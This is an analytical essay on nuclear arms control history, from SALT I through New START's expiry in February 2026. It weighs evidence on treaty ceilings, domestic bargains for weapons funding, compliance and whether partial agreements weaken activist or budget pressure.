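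The part of SALT I that dealt with offensive weapons ran for five years from 1972. It froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. Each side could add some launchers on submarines if it retired older missiles. The agreement did not limit bombers, shorter-range missiles or the number of warheads on each missile.

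| | About 1970 | About 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American launchers, including bombers | 2,200 | 2,280 | 2,250 |
| American strategic warheads | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,600 |
| Soviet launchers, including bombers | 1,800 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Soviet strategic warheads | 2,000 | 6,500 | 10,300 |

Over the twenty years, the two sides' launchers increased by about a fifth, while their warheads more than tripled. The governments declared the 1980 launcher figures in June 1979, and they declared all the 1990 figures for the START I talks, under counting rules that understate the weapons on bombers. The other figures are rounded estimates and could be wrong by a tenth or more.

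The launcher freeze probably did not drive the superpowers to put more warheads on each missile. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before SALT I, and had already decided to put them on more than a thousand missiles. The Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. *Disarmament in History and at Present*, an essay published by the Russian International Affairs Council, blames Washington for starting this round and presents Moscow as forced to catch up. According to the essay, MIRVs created the threat of a disarming first strike even though the two sides had roughly equal numbers of launchers.

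The freeze may at least have stopped the growth in Soviet launchers. The United States had added none since 1967 and had no plans to, so the freeze did not constrain it. The Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 land-based missiles a year in the late 1960s, but this growth had slowed sharply by 1971, a year before SALT I was signed. By then Soviet designers were preparing new missiles with several warheads to put in the existing silos, so Moscow may have been ready to stop anyway. Defenders of SALT I can argue that it kept the earlier buildup from continuing, but without better access to Soviet records, nobody can say whether the prospect of an agreement contributed to the slowdown.

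Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told Congress that his support for SALT I depended on funding for a new missile submarine, the Trident, and a new bomber, the B-1. Both projects were older than the agreement, so it can at most have sped them up and protected them from cuts.

### Missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day in 1972, was much stricter. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the American position changed with the mood of Congress. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of defensive missiles at a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first stage, and the vice-president's casting vote saved it. Laird gave up on twelve sites for the time being and backed a limit of two, the number Congress had approved.

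By 1971 Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, believed that Congress would fund four missile-defence sites, and the Pentagon now asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Moscow refused, and Nixon settled for two each. The two governments later reduced the limit to one each. The United States finished its single site in 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to shut it down.

This history can support either side. The limit was originally copied from what Congress would pay for, and permissive ceilings come about in this way. But the Pentagon was pressing for more, and Congress seemed increasingly willing to agree, so the treaty probably prevented some American sites and may also have prevented a Soviet response to them. Congress also closed the one permitted site, which shows that a country does not always build up to its ceiling.

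The Pentagon had accepted the treaty as a way to gain time, and its officials made sure it allowed testing at agreed ranges and research on new technologies, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. They also insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

The Soviet Union created one loophole itself. RIAC recounts that Moscow was testing a large laser in Kazakhstan, which it hoped might one day shoot down missiles, and asked for a statement that the two sides would discuss defences based on "other physical principles" if anyone invented them. The laser failed, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration used the statement to argue that the treaty allowed it to develop and test defences in space. It spent $14.7 billion on the programme between 1985 and 1989. Competition had moved from deployment to research, which the treaty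 left room for. A Senate committee rejected the administration's interpretation, and the United States deployed no defences in space.

### Vladivostok and SALT II

In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for a treaty to replace SALT I. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs.

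The American armed forces planned to put MIRVs on 550 Minuteman missiles, 496 Poseidon missiles and 240 of the new Trident missiles. The total of 1,286 was 34 below the ceiling of 1,320. The Soviet Union was just beginning to deploy MIRVs, and five years later it still had only 752 missiles with them. It would have had to give up about a hundred old launchers to meet the larger limit on all launchers. Ford treated the ceiling as a target, telling reporters that the United States had an obligation to keep its forces up to it and that his budget would aim to do so.

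Defenders of Vladivostok argue that equal totals were valuable in themselves. The Senate had demanded equality after SALT I, and without it there might have been no further treaty. Defenders can also argue that a ceiling just above planned force levels keeps those plans from growing. Military planners had previously asked for more than they got, and in a bad year they might have done so again. That is possible, but nobody has produced an American plan from 1974 that supports it.

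SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in June 1979, was considerably tighter. It would have limited each side to 2,250 launchers by the end of 1981. The United States declared 2,283, including more than two hundred bombers in storage, so it would have lost almost no working launchers. The Soviet Union declared 2,504 and would have had to scrap 254. The treaty limited each side to 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, which left room for the Soviet Union to add 448 and the United States 154.

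The strongest argument for SALT II is a less-noticed provision that limited each land-based missile to ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 of its largest missile, the SS-18, and American officials thought that each could carry twenty or more. At twenty apiece, those missiles alone would have carried 3,080 more warheads than at ten. The Soviet Union kept to ten despite this room for growth. It is uncertain whether it would have gone higher without the treaty, since carrying more warheads would have meant using lighter, less powerful ones.

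New weapons came with this treaty as well. Eleven days before the signing, Carter approved full development of the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, partly to reassure senators who doubted the treaty. The air force had wanted the MX for years, but the treaty helped to settle when it was approved. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but the United States went on to build the MX. For several years both governments still kept roughly within the main limits, and each retired old missile submarines to make room for new ones, though the Soviet Union never made the promised cut to 2,250.

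The American cruise missile and the Soviet SS-20 both bore out Bull's warning. In 1973 Henry Kissinger urged a doubtful Pentagon to keep the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies low to avoid radar, alive as a bargaining chip. Within a few years the armed services had found so many uses for it that they fought to keep it out of SALT II's limits. The treaty restricted long-range cruise missiles on bombers and left the rest largely to a temporary protocol. Meanwhile the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile whose range was too short for SALT to cover.

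### Which charges the record supports

Permissive ceilings were more a feature of the 1970s than of arms control in general. The launcher freeze of 1972 required nothing of the Americans, and the Vladivostok limit on MIRVs required almost nothing of either side. The Washington treaty, by contrast, allowed the American admirals only half of what they wanted. One likely reason for the difference is who shaped the limits. Hughes drew up his 1921 offer with the help of two navy officials and over the protests of the General Board, whereas the SALT limits had to satisfy defence officials whose support the president needed in the Senate.

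Treaty ceilings became targets for cruisers and in Ford's budget. They did not become targets for American missile defences or for the American fleet of the 1920s, when Congress authorised eight heavy cruisers and at first paid for only two. A legislature that dislikes a weapon can evidently leave a treaty allowance unused. Roosevelt built the navy up towards the treaty limits after 1933, but by then he was worried about Japan.

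In every case, competition moved to whatever the treaties left unrestricted. It is less clear how much of that shift the treaties caused, because MIRVs and underground tests both came before the agreements that supposedly produced them. The evidence of causation is strongest in the naval case, where navies designed ships to fit the treaty's wording. This is also the only case in which the size of the diversion can be compared with that of the cut, and the cut was larger.

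The best-documented charge is that governments buy weapons to win domestic support for treaties. The evidence comes from the safeguards of 1963, Laird's conditions in 1972 and the MX in 1979. In each case the president bargained with people whose support he needed, and the bargain favoured programmes that already had powerful supporters. The record supports the modest claim that treaties protected these programmes and improved their timing more firmly than the claim that the weapons would not have existed without the treaties.

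Senghaas's larger prediction was that agreements would keep avoiding the weapons that armed forces value. The London treaty covered the cruisers that the Washington treaty had left out, and it held the navies to fewer than they had planned. SALT II covered the MIRVs that SALT I had left out, but apart from limiting the warheads per missile, it set its ceilings high enough for both sides to keep adding MIRVs. By 1979, after ten years of negotiating over offensive missiles, neither superpower had agreed to give up a modern one.

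## Did later treaties cut arsenals, and what happened when they ended?

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the first agreement that made the superpowers destroy modern missiles. It banned all their land-based missiles in that range, both nuclear and conventional. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet total included every SS-20, the missile that SALT had failed to cover. The treaty is the clearest counterexample to Senghaas's prediction that agreements would go on sparing the weapons that armed forces value.

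The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side's long-range forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and halved the Soviet force of SS-18s. Its successor, START II, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but never came into force. New START, signed in 2010, set limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). It also limited launchers and bombers, deployed or not, to 800.

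| Treaty and what it counted | Side | Before | Limit | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, missiles | United States | 846 | 0 | 0 |
| INF, missiles | Soviet Union | 1,846 | 0 | 0 |
| START I, warheads | United States | 10,563 | 6,000 | 5,949 |
| START I, warheads | Soviet Union, then Russia | 10,271 | 6,000 | 5,518 |
| New START, warheads | United States | 1,800 | 1,550 | 1,350 |
| New START, warheads | Russia | 1,537 | 1,550 | 1,444 |

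The governments declared these figures themselves. The START I and New START figures aren't directly comparable, because START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, while New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles and counted each bomber as one warhead.

The last row weakens the case for New START, because Russia was already under the warhead limit on the day the treaty took effect. Russia also had only 521 deployed missiles and bombers that day, against a limit of 700, and 527 by 2018, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Only the limit on all launchers, deployed or not, required Russia to cut. The treaty was tighter for the United States, which had to take 250 warheads and 182 missiles and bombers out of service.

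None of the three treaties required anyone to destroy a warhead. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that the United States has about 5,042 warheads, of which 1,342 are retired and waiting to be dismantled. The other 3,700 are more than twice the number New START allowed it to deploy.

### What the later treaties took from SALT

SALT I created a standing commission where officials could raise suspected violations in private, and it protected the satellites each side used to count the other's launchers. The INF Treaty, START I and New START each had a similar commission and the same protection for satellites.

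The counting rules also carried over. Satellite images show a silo but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. SALT II therefore treated every missile of a type as having MIRVs if either side had ever tested that type with them. START I went further and assigned each type a number of warheads, counting the SS-18 as carrying ten, the maximum SALT II had set.

START I cut the SS-18s from 308 to 154, which removed 1,540 warheads at ten per missile. Without the inherited limit on warheads per missile, the Soviet Union could have put twenty on each remaining SS-18 and still had 3,080, as many as before the cut. The limit had looked minor in 1979, but twelve years later it made a much larger reduction meaningful. This is the best single piece of evidence that a partial limit can prepare for a deeper one.

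Disagreement over on-site inspection had stalled the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, and SALT did not provide for it. The INF Treaty did, allowing twenty short-notice inspections a year at first. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, because it made a missile that resembled the SS-20. START I kept the post at Votkinsk and let inspectors count the warheads on missiles they chose. New START allowed eighteen inspections a year but had no resident inspectors. These later treaties combined SALT's units of counting with the INF Treaty's on-site inspections, which is roughly how gradualists expect a series of treaties to develop.

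### Gorbachev, the Cold War and cuts without a treaty

The rival explanation is that political change led to the cuts, and the treaties only formalised them. The commission, the satellites and the counting rules were all available between 1979 and 1985 but produced no reductions. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks at the end of 1983, when the first new American missiles reached Western Europe. Progress came only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He also accepted intrusive inspection, which every earlier Soviet leader had refused.

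Gorbachev himself is a more convincing cause than the end of the Cold War. The INF Treaty came almost two years before the Berlin Wall opened, and Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on START I's main limits, 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, at Reykjavik in October 1986. The end of the Cold War probably made the limits easy to meet. The Soviet Union broke up five months after START I was signed, and Russia could not have afforded to keep the old force.

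Cuts that no treaty required are the strongest support for the political explanation. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. The exchange fits Osgood's method at least as well as Kennedy's moves of 1963, and this time it removed thousands of weapons. But Bush gave up little that he wanted. Short-range missiles in a united Germany could hit little except Germany and its newly friendly neighbours, and the failed coup in Moscow that August had made US officials anxious to see Soviet tactical weapons secured.

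According to declassified annual figures, which exclude retired warheads, the American nuclear stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to 11,500 in 1993, before START I took effect in December 1994. It fell again from 10,000 in 2003 to 5,700 in 2007, when George W. Bush decided that the country needed fewer. By 2023 it was about 3,700. Those two periods account for roughly four-fifths of the decline since 1990, and no treaty required the United States to shrink the stockpile during either of them.

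That slightly overstates the case, because the United States had signed START I in 1991 and some of the weapons it retired early were ones the treaty would have removed anyway. Unilateral cuts also had a drawback that emerged later. Nobody inspected the tactical weapons Russia promised to eliminate, so outsiders can still only estimate how many it kept. The dates suggest that changes in political relations determined when large cuts were possible, while the treaties made some of those cuts countable and harder to reverse.

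### What the Senate got for New START

Craig and Ruzicka called $85 billion in nuclear spending the price of the Senate's approval of New START, and a letter from senators supports their view. In December 2009, four months before Obama signed the treaty, all forty Republican senators and the independent Joseph Lieberman wrote to him that further cuts would not be in the national interest without a significant programme to modernise the arsenal. The letter had more than the 34 senators needed to block a treaty.

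The weapons laboratories and factories had a budget of $6.4 billion for 2010, and the Obama administration asked for $7 billion for 2011. In May 2010 it sent the Senate a plan to spend $80 billion on them over ten years, and it planned to spend more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers over the same period. In November, with the vote on New START still in doubt, it raised the ten-year figure for the laboratories and factories to about $85 billion. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, six more than necessary. Its resolution required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three kinds of delivery system. Jon Kyl, the Republican who had led the bargaining, voted against the treaty.

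New START seems to have caused only some of this spending. If the laboratories' budget had stayed at $6.4 billion a year, they would have received $64 billion over the decade, so the plan added about $21 billion before inflation. The $5 billion added in November is very hard to explain without the vote. The treaty's role in the other $16 billion is less clear, because the laboratories' buildings were old and the administration had its own reasons to repair them. Much of the $100 billion for delivery systems would have been needed just to keep existing weapons working, and the navy had begun planning a replacement for its ageing submarines before the treaty.

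The promise did not bind Congress, either. For 2012 Congress gave the laboratories less than the plan required, and the administration then postponed a plutonium facility that senators had been promised. But the programme survived and grew. Erin Dumbacher, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, says it began after New START was ratified and puts its cost at $1 trillion or more, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised by Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*. By 2024 the Sentinel, the new land-based missile, was 81 per cent over budget, at nearly $141 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. Engineering problems explain that overrun better than what the senators wrote in 2009.

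The bargain therefore looks like those of 1963, 1972 and 1979, but is better documented. New START also influenced the size of the forces the money bought. Both countries planned their new forces on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists.

### Why good compliance can mislead

Governments mostly keep the arms treaties they sign. Some scholars of international law concluded from high compliance, in arms control and elsewhere, that treaties need little enforcement and that most violations come from confusion or lack of means. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom disputed this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can easily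 keep an agreement that requires almost no change, so high compliance may just mean that they signed shallow agreements.

The statistical problem is selection, because governments choose which agreements to sign. Suppose that a government gains 2 from cheating for every unit of depth, and that its rivals can punish cheating with a loss of 10. It will keep agreements up to a depth of 5 and break deeper ones. If negotiators foresee this, they will sign only agreements of depth 5 or less, and a researcher will find perfect compliance. If the available punishment were only 2, negotiators would stop at a depth of 1, and compliance would again be perfect. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the compliance rate how deep the agreements are or whether enforcement matters, and cannot safely infer from past compliance that governments would keep a treaty of depth 8.

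New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The State Department still judged that Russia "did not engage in any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024, as FAS reports. The warhead limit had not required Russia to make any cuts, so Russia may have shown this restraint without inspections because the limit suited it.

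The INF Treaty required more, and Russia violated it. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of a previously banned range sixteen days later. In 2024 it sent launchers for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Since both governments wanted these weapons and deployed them once they were free to, the treaty had probably been restraining them. Even though it ended in a violation, three decades of restraint may be a better record than full compliance with a limit that nobody minds. START I is harder to judge. It required deep cuts when the Soviet Union signed it, but by the deadline Russia was too poor to keep many of those weapons anyway, so the treaty constrained it much less.

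Researchers can correct for selection only if they can compare many states. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried this for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then compared members with non-members that had similar inclinations. Members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty did more than attract countries with no interest in a bomb. The adjustment is imperfect, because a government may decide against a bomb for reasons that its treaty record doesn't reflect, such as an ally's protection.

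Correcting for which states join a treaty can also change the conclusion about its effect. Earlier research had concluded that an International Monetary Fund commitment not to restrict currency payments changed members' behaviour. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) re-examined the commitment and found that most of this apparent effect disappeared after accounting for the kind of states that accepted it.

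No such study is possible for limits between the United States and Russia, because they are the only pair of their kind. The nearest substitute is to observe what the two countries do when a limit ends.

### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, a Washington non-profit. On the day the treaty expired, he opposed keeping the limits and asked for a better deal, PBS (2026) reported. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said arms control without China was no longer possible. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake agreement to do nothing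 drastic for six months.

Moscow said it would go on observing the limits anyway. In July Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, accused Washington of choosing an arms race by refusing to do the same (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). By August the talks were at an impasse, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. On 1 October Putin again offered to return to negotiations, but later that month Ryabkov said there was no bilateral dialogue, Vedomosti reported.

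China has refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its forces are so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, its disarmament envoy said (Fortune, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, with more in production. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi also proposed a channel for crisis communication (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*), but China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first.

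The three governments have also quarrelled over nuclear tests. The United States accuses China of testing in secret by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock. It blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). China says it is keeping its promise not to test. In November a Russian envoy said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond if another power tested first (Panamericana, *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*).

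Both former parties could add warheads without building a single new missile. FAS estimates how many:

| Where the weapons would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 more | about 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | up to 800 in storage | hundreds in storage |

Bombers could be loaded fastest, in days or weeks. But New START counted each bomber as one warhead whatever it carried, so loading them would hardly have affected the treaty total. Loading American submarines would take many months because they would have to return to port in turn, and the land-based missiles would take longer still. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said of the Russians in an interview excerpted by Russia Matters, "They can sprint away from us". She expects Russia to be faster because it never stopped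 deploying missiles with MIRVs.

The US Air Force says it is ready to put more warheads on its Minuteman missiles if the president orders it (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). Supporters were still arguing for such an order at the end of October. Balzer (2026), for example, wrote in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration "would be right" to add them. The air force's 450 planned Sentinel silos will replace 450 old ones rather than add to them, although up to 120 of the new silos may be on newly bought land (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

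Ten months without New START is too short to tell whether the treaty was restraining either country. If the two arsenals stay near its limit of 1,550, the limit may never have mattered, or each government may be holding back because it expects the other to respond. If they grow, the treaty may have been restraining them, or China's build-up may have changed what Washington wants. A modest increase would also be hard to detect. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023 and the United States followed, so each now relies on satellites and other intelligence. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, considers the loss of this information more serious than the loss of the limits, and wants the next treaty to focus on inspections and information instead of numbers.

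An earlier gap suggests that the lack of a treaty limit does not by itself cause an arms race. SALT I's limits on offensive weapons expired in 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and the United States deliberately exceeded its limits in 1986. The two countries then had no working limit on long-range missiles and bombers until START I took effect in 1994, so FAS is not quite right to call 2026 the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons. The American stockpile fell by more than half over those eight years, but relations were improving quickly and the ABM Treaty still restricted missile defences. No formal nuclear arms control agreement now constrains the two countries, as Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told Congress in April.

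American submarines may provide the clearest evidence. To meet New START's limits, the navy disabled four of the twenty-four missile tubes on each of its fourteen submarines, or 56 in all. Russia complained in 2018 that the United States had no right to leave converted launchers out of its total. Congress has since provided $62 million to reopen the tubes from March 2026, although FAS expects strong opposition inside the government. In October, Howard (2026), a navy officer arguing for a larger fleet in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, still counted twenty working tubes on each boat. The navy closed the other four only because of the treaty, so reopening them would be good evidence that the limit had restrained it. It would also support Russia's complaint that the conversion was too easy to undo.

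## Do partial agreements weaken the pressure for stronger ones?

Whether Washington and Moscow replace New START depends partly on how much domestic pressure they face to do so. Two opposed camps believe earlier agreements weakened that pressure. Disarmers think a modest treaty ends the campaign for a stronger one, while hawks think it ends the public's willingness to pay for defence.

Hawks put their case to the Senate in 1963. Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014) quotes General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on their fear that "a euphoria in the West" would make the allies less vigilant. Robert Strausz-Hupé, who wanted to free Eastern Europe from Soviet rule, objected to the idea that the two sides were moving step by step into détente. Twenty years later Richard Perle, a Reagan defence official, wrote that democracies "will not sacrifice to protect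 their security" unless they feel threatened, and that every show of cooperation with Moscow made them feel safer (American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*).

Both camps expect a treaty to reduce fear, but they have different fears in mind, and a treaty that calmed both would prove both camps right. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, observes that Americans feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and that the stronger fear at any moment set the political climate. A treaty that mainly calms the fear of war should shrink the peace movement while military spending holds up. If it mainly calms the fear of the Soviet Union, spending should fall, and demands for disarmament might even grow, because a less threatening rival seems a safer partner.

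### American activists after 1963

The best-documented decline in public pressure followed the partial test ban of 1963. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes the movement that preceded the ban. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, drew thousands to a rally in Madison Square Garden in 1960. In February 1962, five thousand students went to Washington to lobby and march.

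By 1965 that figure was 16 per cent. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after only twenty-five turned up.

In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that calm over Cuba, the test ban and hints of better relations with Moscow had encouraged the public to turn to other things. More direct evidence comes from Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), which became the leading radical student group of the decade. In a 1963 manifesto it cited the test ban as a sign that Kennedy's officials understood the need for agreements to prevent nuclear war. It then concentrated on organising the poor and opposing American intervention abroad. A campaign for a complete test ban would have needed such students, but they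 gave the partial ban as a reason to work on something else.

Boyer discusses four other causes besides this impression of progress:

- Tests had moved underground and civil defence drills had faded, so the weapons no longer intruded on daily life.
- The government promoted civilian nuclear power with great enthusiasm, and the hopeful image of the atom displaced the frightening one.
- Nuclear strategy became the business of a few experts, whose theory of deterrence made large arsenals seem safe.
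- The Vietnam War absorbed the protesters, and the New Left, the student radicalism of the 1960s, scorned SANE's cautious methods.

By the later 1960s, Vietnam overshadowed every other issue. In July 1966 SANE's own board put disarmament ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters. Asked in 1969 to name the two or three most important national problems, 63 per cent of Americans polled mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. But the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major escalation of February 1965. At least one student group had already switched to Vietnam in the autumn of 1963, so the war may explain a little of the early decline, though hardly most of it. The treaty and the accompanying thaw explain the first year of decline better than they explain the next ten.

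Many campaigners had joined because radioactive strontium was turning up in milk, and the treaty removed most of the source. Their departure is therefore a sign of success rather than false reassurance. But the treaty also made the remaining tests easier to ignore. *Arms Control and German Fears*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times review, suggests that the treaty may have made testing more acceptable to the public by putting it out of sight.

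Outside the United States, the movement against nuclear weapons declined later in the decade. Its Easter marches drew about 200,000 people in thirteen countries in 1962 and half a million in twenty countries by 1964, the year after the test ban treaty. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the later decline both to activists' exhaustion and to the belief that the test ban and détente had ended the crisis.

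It is also doubtful that a stronger movement would have won a complete ban. Kennedy wanted one, but according to Miller he settled for the partial version because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs and thought the Senate would not ratify a treaty without their support. Public pressure was not enough then, when the movement was near its height, and there is little reason to think the same amount would have been enough in 1965.

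### Defence budgets after a signature

The hawks' version is easier to check, because governments publish their budgets. If treaties make taxpayers complacent, military spending should grow more slowly after a treaty is signed than before. The table shows how American military spending, adjusted for consumer prices, changed over the three years before and the three years after each of four agreements. The figures are calculated from the American government's historical budget data.

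| Agreement | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | +7% | +3% |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | −16% | −15% |
| SALT II, 1979 | +2% | +20% |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | +13% | −8% |

The test ban fits the hawks' prediction better than the table suggests. Spending fell by about 8 per cent in the first two years, before Vietnam pushed it up. But the big missile programmes of the early 1960s were nearing completion, so some fall was likely anyway. After SALT I, spending kept declining at the same pace as before, while American troops were leaving Vietnam. Spending rose sharply after SALT II, but the unratified treaty is a poor test because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan only six months later. The largest swing in the direction the hawks predicted came after the INF Treaty. But Congress had stopped granting real increases two years before that treaty, and the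 Soviet threat was fading for reasons much more important than a ban on one class of missile.

Researchers who examined the question in the 1980s found no lulling either. *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) collected case studies, including a chapter by Sean Lynn-Jones on "lulling and stimulating effects". According to *Foreign Affairs*, the book's evidence showed that agreements had not led the United States to spend less on defence, "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had commissioned the book and had an interest in that answer, but the safeguards of 1963 and the Pentagon's conditions for SALT I support the same conclusion. The safeguards were meant to guard against euphoria and, according to Arms Control Wonk, led to more than 700 underground tests. Fear of lulling may therefore have increased spending more than any lulling reduced it.

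Even sceptics of arms control know of this effect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) lists continued support for nuclear modernisation among the benefits people expect from arms control. In 1972, Henry Kissinger gave a different answer to senators who worried about euphoria. He argued that if national survival required a weapons programme, the country should be able to pay for it without keeping up tension for that purpose.

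A longer historical comparison gives the hawks some support. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, found that military spending stayed restrained for about three years after a treaty and then began to build up again. The same pause followed treaties that only set humanitarian rules for fighting, so limits on weapons can hardly explain it, though reassurance might. But spending had typically begun to fall before governments signed treaties on armaments, which suggests a calm period often produced both the treaty and the lower budgets. A three-year pause is also much less than what hawks fear, which is that a country will discover its weakness too late.

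### The Freeze

If signing treaties weakens the anti-nuclear movement, a long period without them should strengthen it. In 1980, when the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", no major arms control treaty had been both signed and ratified since 1972. The Call asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith recalled that delegates to that year's Democratic convention thought supporters of this freeze "slightly eccentric". By early 1984, Miller reports, all but one of the contenders for the party's presidential nomination had endorsed a freeze. In the autumn of 1983, about five million people joined anti-nuclear demonstrations around the world, according to Peace Magazine. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, which had warned in 1972 that treaties would become an excuse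 for inaction, was among the groups that grew into mass movements.

The timing fits the disarmers' theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation for the protests. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and pursued a large military build-up, and members of his administration talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. Peace Magazine attributes the protests mostly to this. Miller adds that the Freeze was a reaction against experts who had spent a decade managing the arms race without controlling it. On this reading, the SALT agreements did not satisfy people for long, and disappointment with them eventually increased the demand for something comprehensive.

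Fear alone cannot explain both movements. Boyer notes that in the 1950s opposition to nuclear testing weakened when relations with Moscow grew tense and strengthened when they eased, the reverse of what happened under Reagan. Perhaps anxiety leads people to protest when their own government alarms them more than Moscow does, and to support defence when Moscow alarms them more.

The Freeze had also lost most of its momentum by the mid-1980s, well before the INF Treaty. Disarmers could answer that the return to negotiations in 1985 reassured people as much as a signed treaty would have. But that would make the theory hard to refute, because there are nearly always some talks or an agreement near the start of a movement's decline. It seems more likely that mass campaigns are hard to sustain for more than a few years, whatever diplomats do.

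### Experiments on partial measures

An experiment can test whether a partial measure weakens support for a stronger one by telling only some participants about the partial measure and comparing the two groups' views. This helps because historical evidence can't show what the same people would have thought without a treaty. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on arms treaties, or on whether AI companies' voluntary commitments reduce support for binding rules. The closest studies are about the environment.

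In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They described companies' voluntary programmes to reduce environmental harm and asked participants about their support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced the demand for strict regulation in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The result for activists matters most here, because one might expect committed campaigners to recognise when a measure is weak.

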